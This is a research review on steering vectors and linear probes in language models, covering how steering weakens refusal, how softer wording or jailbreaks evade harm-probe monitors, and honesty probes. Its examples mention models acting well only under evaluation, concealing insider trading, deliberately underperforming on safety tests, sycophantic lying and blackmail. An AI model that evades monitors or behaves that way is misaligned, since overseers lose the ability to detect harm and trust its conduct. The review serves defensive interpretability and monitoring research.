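The same linear model can predict side effects before anyone steers. Ong and colleagues used 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model to fit two things: a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at a later layer, and a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activation from the one at the steered layer. The forecast is

predicted effect of i on j = rⱼᵀWvᵢ

which is gⱼ·vᵢ with gⱼ = Wᵀrⱼ.

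The test of direction used the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects. The new method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of these cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity between the two steering vectors was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference from the new method was not statistically significant in any model. The new method was better at ranking side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector. For predicting the size of an effect alone, the target behaviour's usual amount of change was a better guide.

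Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to measured steering effects, then applied them to the activation changes from new steering vectors. The rank correlation with the true side effects was 0.65 to 0.70. In Gemma-3-4B, probes trained on ordinary text reached only 0.33 on the same activation changes. A linear probe can therefore account for much of the pattern of side effects, but one that recognises a behaviour in ordinary text is often the wrong one to use.

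### Unsafe answers to plain requests

Refusal is one of 67 behaviours in this audit. Three other studies measured how often steered models give unsafe answers to harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors that a developer might use to make a model more helpful or make it reply in JSON. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and interest in self-preservation. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested random directions and latents from a sparse autoencoder. The results below are for requests with no special wording to get past the model's refusals.

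| Vector | Model | Unsafe answers, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (Xiong and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 2% → 38.5% |
| JSON format (Xiong and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 0% → 11.5% |
| Nine traits (Li and colleagues) | Six models | average change of 1.5 to 4.2 points, up or down |
| Random, average of 1,000 (Korznikov and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 4.6% |
| Random, average of 1,000 (Korznikov and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 3.8% |
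| Autoencoder latents, average of 1,000 (Korznikov and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 4.6% |

The first two rows are among the larger effects that Xiong and colleagues found, and the other rows are averages, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

The compliance vector comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. It is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it is unsurprising that steering with it also reduces refusals of harmful requests. For Llama-3-8B, the harm still outweighed the benefit, since refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0% while unsafe answers rose by 36.5 percentage points.

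JSON steering is a clearer case of a side effect, because the format of a reply has no obvious connection with safety. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. On another set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusal rates by 2 to 15 points when scored by one judge model, and by 3 to 5 points when scored by another. The two judges' scores put the refusal rate of the unsteered Llama-3-8B at 25% and 86%, so at least one judge is a poor measure of refusal.

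Xiong and colleagues removed most of the damage from compliance steering by changing the data used to compute the vector. They computed a new one from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful instructions paired with refusals. With the new vector, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector in the same test and 4% with no steering. This result would be expected if the original direction had the same fault as the harm direction that had picked up chemistry. The new vector may also have been weaker, but its benefit, one fewer refusal in 100 harmless prompts, was too small to measure properly.

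Steering that changes a model's safety only slightly on plain requests can change it much more under attack. Li and colleagues added simple instructions to harmful requests, such as telling the model to begin by agreeing to help. Steering then raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. Xiong and colleagues used an automated attack that rewrites a request until it works. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

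The vectors that lower the risk have drawbacks too. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models safer under attack, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. An audit that counted only unsafe answers would have recorded this vector as an improvement.

### Why random directions can break refusal

Korznikov and colleagues used steering strengths of 50% to 75% of the average length of an activation. At the strength they used for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so it was still working normally in most respects. Although they counted incoherent answers as safe, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors made the model answer at least five of 100 harmful requests.

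Vectors with an identifiable meaning were no safer. The most damaging latent, which broke refusal on 35 requests, seemed to represent verbs of possibility such as "might". In *Rogue Scalpel*, a post about the paper, one of the researchers adds results for difference-in-means vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B switch language. Harmful compliance was 12.4% with the Russian vector and 0.9% with the Arabic one. The researcher suspects this ordering is specific to the model.

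These results seem to conflict with the random control in the 67-behaviour audit, where scores barely moved. One likely reason is that the audit's steering was weak. Ong and colleagues often steered Gemma-3-4B at 2% of the typical activation length, and even 7.5 times that is only 15%. Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose steering turns 4.6% of refusals into full answers, and each of these lowers the refusal score by 3 points. The average on harmful requests then falls by 0.14. If harmful requests make up one of six prompt sets, the overall average falls by 0.023, which is below the smallest coupling the audit could typically detect, about 0.10.

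The fitted line could also miss such failures. If a random vector weakens refusal whether it is added or subtracted, the score peaks at zero strength and falls on both sides, so the best straight line through it is flat. A safety audit should therefore report how often the model answers unsafely at each strength, as well as the average slope.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with nonlinear safety mechanisms, partly because a vector that breaks refusal on one request often fails on another. But they also averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on a single request about bombs, and tested the result on 99 other requests. In Falcon3-7B, the averaged vector raised harmful compliance to 63.4%, from 5.7% with ordinary random vectors. Across models, the average increase was fourfold, although the averaged vector did worse than random steering in Qwen2.5-32B.

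A shared linear direction would explain why averaging works. Suppose each successful vector has length one and a small component c along a direction that weakens refusal, and is otherwise random. In the average of 20 such vectors, that component is still c, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 1/√20. Rescaling the average to length one makes the component about √20·c, or 4.5 times its original size. The vectors transfer poorly between requests, which suggests that different requests are sensitive to different directions, but the success of the average suggests that the requests also have something in common.

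A simple test would be to steer with each random vector and then with its negative. If refusal depends on a linear score, a vector that lowers the score should raise it when reversed. If the vector and its negative both stop the model from refusing the same request, the effect is nonlinear.

### Does similarity to the refusal direction predict the risk?

Li and colleagues found strong support for the idea that steering vectors affect safety because they overlap with the refusal direction. If so, developers could check a new vector by computing its cosine with that direction. For each vector, the researchers compared this cosine to how quickly the share of unsafe answers changed with steering strength. When the requests told the model to begin by agreeing, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in that rate in five of six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. On plain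 requests, it explained 61% to 92% across all six.

Ong and colleagues found no significant correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on the refusal score. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in their three models, and the 95% intervals exclude any positive correlation above 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the 30 most harmful latents had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction.

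The two audits differ in most respects, but they share one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests with an unsafe answer | Score for how strictly the model refuses or adds warnings |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests | 96 varied prompts, 16 of them borderline |
| Vectors | 9, mostly for attitudes and traits | 46 to 51, for how an assistant answers |
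| Correlation of cosine with refusal in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96, on plain requests, counting fewer unsafe answers as more refusal | −0.11 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two correlations, even though Li and colleagues had only nine vectors. If we treat these as a random sample, the 95% interval for their correlation is about 0.82 to 0.99, while the interval for Ong and colleagues is −0.39 to 0.19. A narrower range of cosines would also weaken a correlation, but with the same slope and noise, the spread of cosines in the larger audit would have to be less than one-seventeenth of that in the smaller one to reduce the correlation from 0.96 to 0.19, the top of the Ong interval.

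Much of the difference probably comes from the outcomes. The refusal score counts heavy warnings as strictness, but a model can add more warnings and still give dangerous instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this score also followed the elaboration pattern more closely than most other behaviours did, so it may partly reflect how elaborate the answers are, which need not have much to do with the refusal direction. The vectors also matter, since the nine traits that researchers chose for their relevance to alignment may all involve agreeing or disagreeing with the user, while a vector for code comments does not.

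The refusal directions probably differ too. Li and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method, which contrasts harmful with harmless requests. Ong and colleagues seem to have used their own vector for strict refusal, which comes from prompts that encourage or discourage refusing.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that overlap with the refusal direction causes the side effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before steering, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal involves other directions too, or that later layers restore the removed component.

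A linear model can reproduce both findings. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0, 0), let refusal depend on g = (1, 2, 0), and let the steering vectors have the form

v = (t, 2t, s)

where t varies between vectors and s makes each one's length equal to one. The cosine with the refusal direction is t and the effect on refusal is g·v = t + 4t = 5t, so the cosine explains 100% of the variance. But removing the refusal component leaves (0, 2t, s), which still has an effect of 4t. The effect falls by only 20%, because in this set of vectors the first entry always comes with a second one that matters more.

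The cosine would be useless for some other sets of vectors. In the earlier example with a refusal score of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the difference-in-means direction was (1, 1, 1). The vector (−1, 0, 1) is perpendicular to that direction, but adding it lowers the score by 2. A vector with a near-zero cosine can therefore still be unsafe even in a linear model, so harmful latents with near-zero cosines are not evidence of nonlinearity.

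An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would scale both sets of steering vectors and some random ones to the same length and add them at the same layer. They would use both sets of prompts, measure both outcomes, and compute cosines with both refusal directions. If the vectors for assistant behaviours also showed a strong correlation with unsafe answers to harmful requests, the disagreement would come from the outcome and the prompts. If they didn't, the nine traits would be a special case. Researchers could also measure g directly, as the average gradient of a refusal score, and test whether g·v predicts the effects of all the vectors at low strength. If it does, refusal responds linearly and the cosine was the wrong measure of overlap.

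### Steering in a system card

Developers already use steering in safety tests of their own models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the alignment assessment in Anthropic's evaluation report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic's researchers were concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during its later training, and that latents related to evaluation became active more often.

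They then steered against this awareness, using those latents and vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a scenario as fictional and one that describes it as real. The model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an interpretability review, cites a rise in misaligned responses from 0% to 8% and treats 8% as more realistic.

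That reading assumes steering changed only the model's belief about whether it was in a test. A vector could also raise the rate by weakening safety behaviour directly, and the results for random directions make this a serious possibility. A rise from 0% to 8% is not far above the 4.6% average for random vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, though the models, steering strengths and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

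The usual control is to steer with unrelated vectors and look for a smaller effect. gentic.news reports an attempt to repeat Anthropic's approach with the open model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Unrelated vectors changed the rate of blackmail about as much as vectors for evaluation awareness did. When unrelated vectors cause a similar change in behaviour, that change is weak evidence about evaluation awareness, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's result was wrong.

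Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that learned from training documents to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering made it act as it would in real use even when the prompt came from an evaluation, so the method can work in at least one artificial case. For a model whose true behaviour is unknown, researchers would still need to compare the steering vector with many others of the same length, and check that misaligned responses increase only when awareness falls.

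## Probing for harmfulness: recognising harm and refusing it

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it avoids the side effects of steering. This makes probes attractive as monitors for harmful requests, especially those the model fails to refuse. To catch those requests, a probe must detect harm itself rather than the model's decision to refuse.

### What the training prompts leave open

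Researchers usually look for a harm direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Suppose an activation has one entry for harm and one for refusal. The two groups average (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1) and the halfway threshold is a score of 1. This probe separates its training data perfectly. But a harmful request that the model answers, (1, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses, (0, 1), both score exactly 1, so the probe can't distinguish them.

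Topic is a third possibility, as with the chemistry prompts, and grammar is a fourth. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* computes a direction from stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". In nine models, this direction separated instructions from statements much better than it separated harmful subjects from neutral ones. A second direction, computed from 20 pairs of instructions with different subjects, such as making a bomb and making a candle, also tracked grammar far more than harm. The post suggests that harm may be nonlinear, or that different kinds of harm may have separate subspaces. The evidence for nonlinearity is weak, because the second direction came from principal component analysis of the 20 differences. That method isn't designed to separate harmful requests from neutral ones, so a linear probe might still find a direction that does.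 The results do show that a direction can easily pick up style, even when the prompts are matched.

### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the mismatched cases to separate harm from refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed tokens added by the chat format. They had found that models refuse much less often without these fixed tokens, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

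At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by the model's response instead. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for this pattern. By the end of the prompt, the model may have misjudged the requests whose response didn't match their harmfulness, in which case the activations at both positions would represent harm.

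They therefore turned to steering. They took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction and called it the harmfulness direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering test couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

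| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer in the way that a change in the model's judgement of harm would. The refusal direction produces "No" both times, even though "No" here means that the bomb request is harmless.

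The test has a weakness, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. With the cake, refusal steering might raise the model's estimate of harm and still produce "No" if it makes that word likely enough. According to a discussion under the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, refusal steering has mixed results without the two prescribed answers, and the model sometimes ignores the question and refuses. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", in balanced order, would make a cleaner test. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm.

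Later work supports the split between recognising harm and refusing it. *HARC* (2026) reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested the split on 15 models with Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard. It compares an activation's similarity to the average activation for harmful requests with its similarity to the average for harmless ones.

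Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. Then

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is zero if both models' scores depend on the request in the same way, because a score that predicts A's refusals well must then predict B's equally badly. For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, which measures the decision almost directly, it was 0.45. The reading at the end of the instruction is therefore largely independent of the particular model's decision.

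### Harm without refusal

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading while the harm reading stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harm reading largely unchanged.

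The multilingual evidence is more ambiguous. *Minionese* tested three models in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, but over 70% in languages with less training data. Probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, but their AUROC fell towards chance in late layers in Yoruba and Zulu. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction from one safety-trained language works in others, so the direction seems to be available in many languages.

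*Minionese* concludes that in the middle group of languages the models recognise harm but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal. A high AUROC is not enough to establish this, because the study trained the probe for each language on pairs of requests that differ in a few words, and the probe may have learned those words. In most of the failures the study classified, both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weakened. In none was harm clearly represented and only refusal suppressed. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79), but with a stronger one in Qwen (r = 0.53). If a stronger harm signal simply produced a stronger refusal signal, the correlation should be positive in all three models.

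Multiple-choice tests also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, an instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability that the reply opened with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05, as expected when the instruction forbids any other reply. The activation's cosine with the refusal direction in a middle layer also fell, from 0.11–0.12 for the open questions to about 0.036, close to the 0.03 for benign ones. The effect on the refusal direction was weak in Qwen3-8B. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure a harmfulness direction, so the model may have recognised the harm but had no way to refuse, or the format may have weakened recognition too.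 In either case, the refusal reading in a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how harmful the model represents a question to be.

### When the harm reading follows the wording

Sometimes a model neither recognises a harmful request nor refuses it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For the 344 requests that it refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one, the harm reading at the end of the instruction fell by 3.8 standard deviations. Most of these requests were still harmful in their softer wording, since two graders judged at least one of the model's answers harmful for 86% of them.

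Latent Guard, a monitor built on this reading, has the same weakness. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those Gemma answered. It can therefore help against a jailbreak that suppresses only refusal, but it is much less useful when the wording weakens the harm signal.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the harm reading was fragile. They tested detectors on 2,248 reworded requests, after training on 2,000 examples of each class:

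| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.65 |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 |
| Probe with a hidden layer, end of instruction | 0.81 |

The probes on the chat model's activations did little better than classifiers on sentence embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model. The clearest exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's.

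Mishra and colleagues set each detector to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. At that setting, the original Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests when it read the end of the instruction and 44% when it read the end of the prompt, while the models refused 32%. But the reading at the end of the prompt tracks the decision to refuse, and part of its apparent advantage comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for stock phrases, and when they audited 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

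These results conflict with the original evaluation, in which Latent Guard matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, for example, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Mishra and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 better in all 15 models. Thresholds may explain part of the difference, because a detector that flags more prompts overall will also catch more jailbreaks.

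Poor training data can make a probe fail much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful questions and one set of ordinary instructions. In Llama-3.1-70B, such a probe was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another dataset. In other tests, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests, because they had learned the style of the question sets. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests, the probes they retested flagged at most about 17%.

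Matching harmful and harmless requests by topic doesn't guarantee a threshold that separates them either. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares such pairs and finds that a harmful request can score above its harmless partner while the two groups still overlap. For example, suppose a probe's score adds a topic term to a harm term. A harmless chemistry request scores 3 and a harmful one 4, while a harmless finance request scores 0 and a harmful one 1. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful finance request also flags the harmless chemistry one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

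Better-balanced training data can help. Karne fine-tuned a text classifier on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When the harmless training prompts also came in all three wordings, the share of harmless indirect requests flagged fell to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful ones. Karne didn't retrain the activation probes this way, so it is uncertain whether they would improve as much.

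### Probes for Gemini

Users of a released system send far more varied inputs than most research datasets contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on changed inputs, including requests buried in very long prompts and conversations that become malicious over several turns.

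The simplest design scores every token with one linear probe and averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

The probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks in long prompts. Averaging scores across tokens could by itself cause such a failure. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, even though the harmful tokens' scores are unchanged.

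A second linear design is trained in the same way but uses the highest moving average of the token scores instead of the overall mean. In the selected design, a small network transforms each activation, learned weights set how much each token counts, and the final score is the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Error rate | Linear, overall mean | Linear, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
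|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

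A linear probe could find attacks in long prompts once it stopped averaging over the whole prompt, but it then flagged three quarters of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe had a better balance of errors, even though Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter inputs. Training an earlier design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error, though the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to add misuse probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses. The methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

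A monitor like this can work whether or not Gemini itself uses the signal, as long as the signal remains reliable on the inputs that users send. The claim that a model recognises harm also requires causal evidence, so the steering test by Zhao and colleagues matters even though their detector proved fragile.

### Two directions in a linear account

A defender of the linear account can accept nearly all of this. Let H be the harm reading, J the effect of a jailbreak, and

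R = H − J

the refusal score, with the model refusing when R is above 0.5. A harmful request with H = 1 normally leads to refusal. A jailbreak with J = 0.8 lowers R to 0.2, so the model answers although H is still 1. Softer wording has the same result by lowering H. This account replaces one direction with two, but it still only adds and subtracts.

Comparing linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer also gives little reason to abandon linearity. On reworded requests, adding a hidden layer didn't improve the median AUROC of 0.81, although it raised the share of harmful requests caught from about 32% to 36% at the same false-alarm rate. Most of the probe failures seem to come from faulty directions or poor ways of combining token scores.

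There is stronger evidence against the assumption that a direction has the same meaning in every context. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Minionese* reports angles of about 85–90°, close to perpendicular, between the harm direction for English and those for the languages with the least training data. An English harm probe would therefore detect little in those languages. The true angles may be smaller, because noise in two fitted directions tends to increase the angle between them, and each language had only 770 prompts of a given type for activations with thousands of dimensions.

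## Probing for honesty: other kinds of lie and later turns of a conversation

Honesty probes, like harm probes, often fail on inputs unlike their training data. The term "honesty probe" is also poorly defined, because researchers don't all train these probes to detect the same thing.

### Truth, belief and intent

The truth of a statement depends on the world, but a language model's beliefs are harder to define. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. A model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie, and a lie is an assertion that contradicts this belief. Intent to deceive is a separate concept, which means making a statement in order to give someone a false belief.

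A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when it says so, though the statement is false. If it says Canberra to mislead a user, it is lying, even though Canberra is the right answer. When a user asks it to play a flat-earther, it says things it doesn't believe without deceiving anyone. It can also deceive without lying, by leaving out a fact the user needed.

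Ideally, a safety monitor would detect intent to deceive. Researchers can't label intent directly, but they can easily collect true and false statements about topics such as cities. They therefore train most probes on such statements or on instructions to lie, and hope the resulting direction will also detect deception that nobody asked for.

### The results that raised hopes

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to tell whether simple statements were true. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. The directions these probes found also affected the models' output. The effect was scored on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as confidently as a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction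 from statements about cities scored 0.85, while a logistic-regression direction from the same statements scored 0.33.

A direction that separated probable from improbable text still scored 0.70 in steering, although it did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets. Successful steering was therefore weak evidence that a direction represented truth. Marks and Tegmark's definition of truth also excluded deception and false answers that a user had requested. Their data included no examples of lying, and neither did the data for the toy network that learned a truth direction.

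Other early probes failed as soon as a statement contained the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second direction. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

τg + τpq

where g is a general truth direction and q is one whose meaning reverses with negation. If g and q are perpendicular, a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + q, and on negated statements its score is

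(g + q)ᵀ(τg − τq) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The probe fails if the two vectors have the same length, and is systematically wrong if q is longer. Training on both kinds of statement separates g from q, so the account is still linear but uses two directions instead of one. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the resulting classifier was 95% accurate on lies that the model told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

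Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, came closer to detecting intent. They trained one probe on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on the replies of characters who had a reason to lie or to tell the truth. The tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The researchers reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and that the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats. They still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

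Part of that detection rate seems to come from how they set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce it only by copying the released code, which pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of averaging them over each response first. *"Did you lie?"* (2026) reports that correcting the calibration lowered detection on the role-play set from 96% to 73.2%. Detection can be low even when a probe's AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases when limited to flagging 1% of neutral turns.

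### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these probes detect one general property. It compares probes for many kinds of truth and lying, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Five datasets cover truth by definition, facts about the world, logic, ethics, and facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.

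They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. The matching honest cases had the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer. For the expectation-inverted set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because the user expected false ones.

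Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from their own dataset, and they transferred well among the five truth types. But probes trained on other datasets scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

The labels partly explain the score of 0.28. In the expectation-inverted set, they are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that had learned literal truth from them would score 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that had learned whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would score close to 1, because a user who asks for a fact expects a true one. The actual score lies between the two, which suggests that the probe learned some of both.

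A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset often fails to find it. They propose that a spectrum of directions coexists, from general ones to those that work in some domains or only one.

The success of the joint probe has another possible explanation, which Ying and colleagues also raise. Suppose each of n domains has its own truth direction uᵢ, all of length one and perpendicular to each other, and that a statement from domain i has the activation tuᵢ, where t is +1 or −1. Then

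w = u₁ + … + uₙ,  wᵀx = t

in every domain, although the domains share nothing. On a new kind of lie with its own perpendicular direction, this probe would always score zero. Good results on held-out examples from the training domains can't distinguish such a sum from a truly general direction.

In their erasure experiments, Ying and colleagues removed the joint probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this. The first five directions all worked across domains. If each domain had only one truth direction, no second probe could work across all of them, because what remains of u₁ to uₙ after removing w adds up to zero, and no probe can score positively on every remainder. Each domain must therefore carry truth along several directions, but the joint probes could still be sums of domain-specific directions.

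The steering results fit the idea of sums somewhat better. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with single-domain directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions.

### Angles between truth probes

Two probes can look almost unrelated and still agree. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well one worked on the other's domain. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, explained 98%:

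cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between their scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well there, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. The low figure for the ordinary cosine is a reason to treat nearly perpendicular probes, including the harm probes for different languages, as weak evidence of separate representations. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes along the rest hardly affect their scores.

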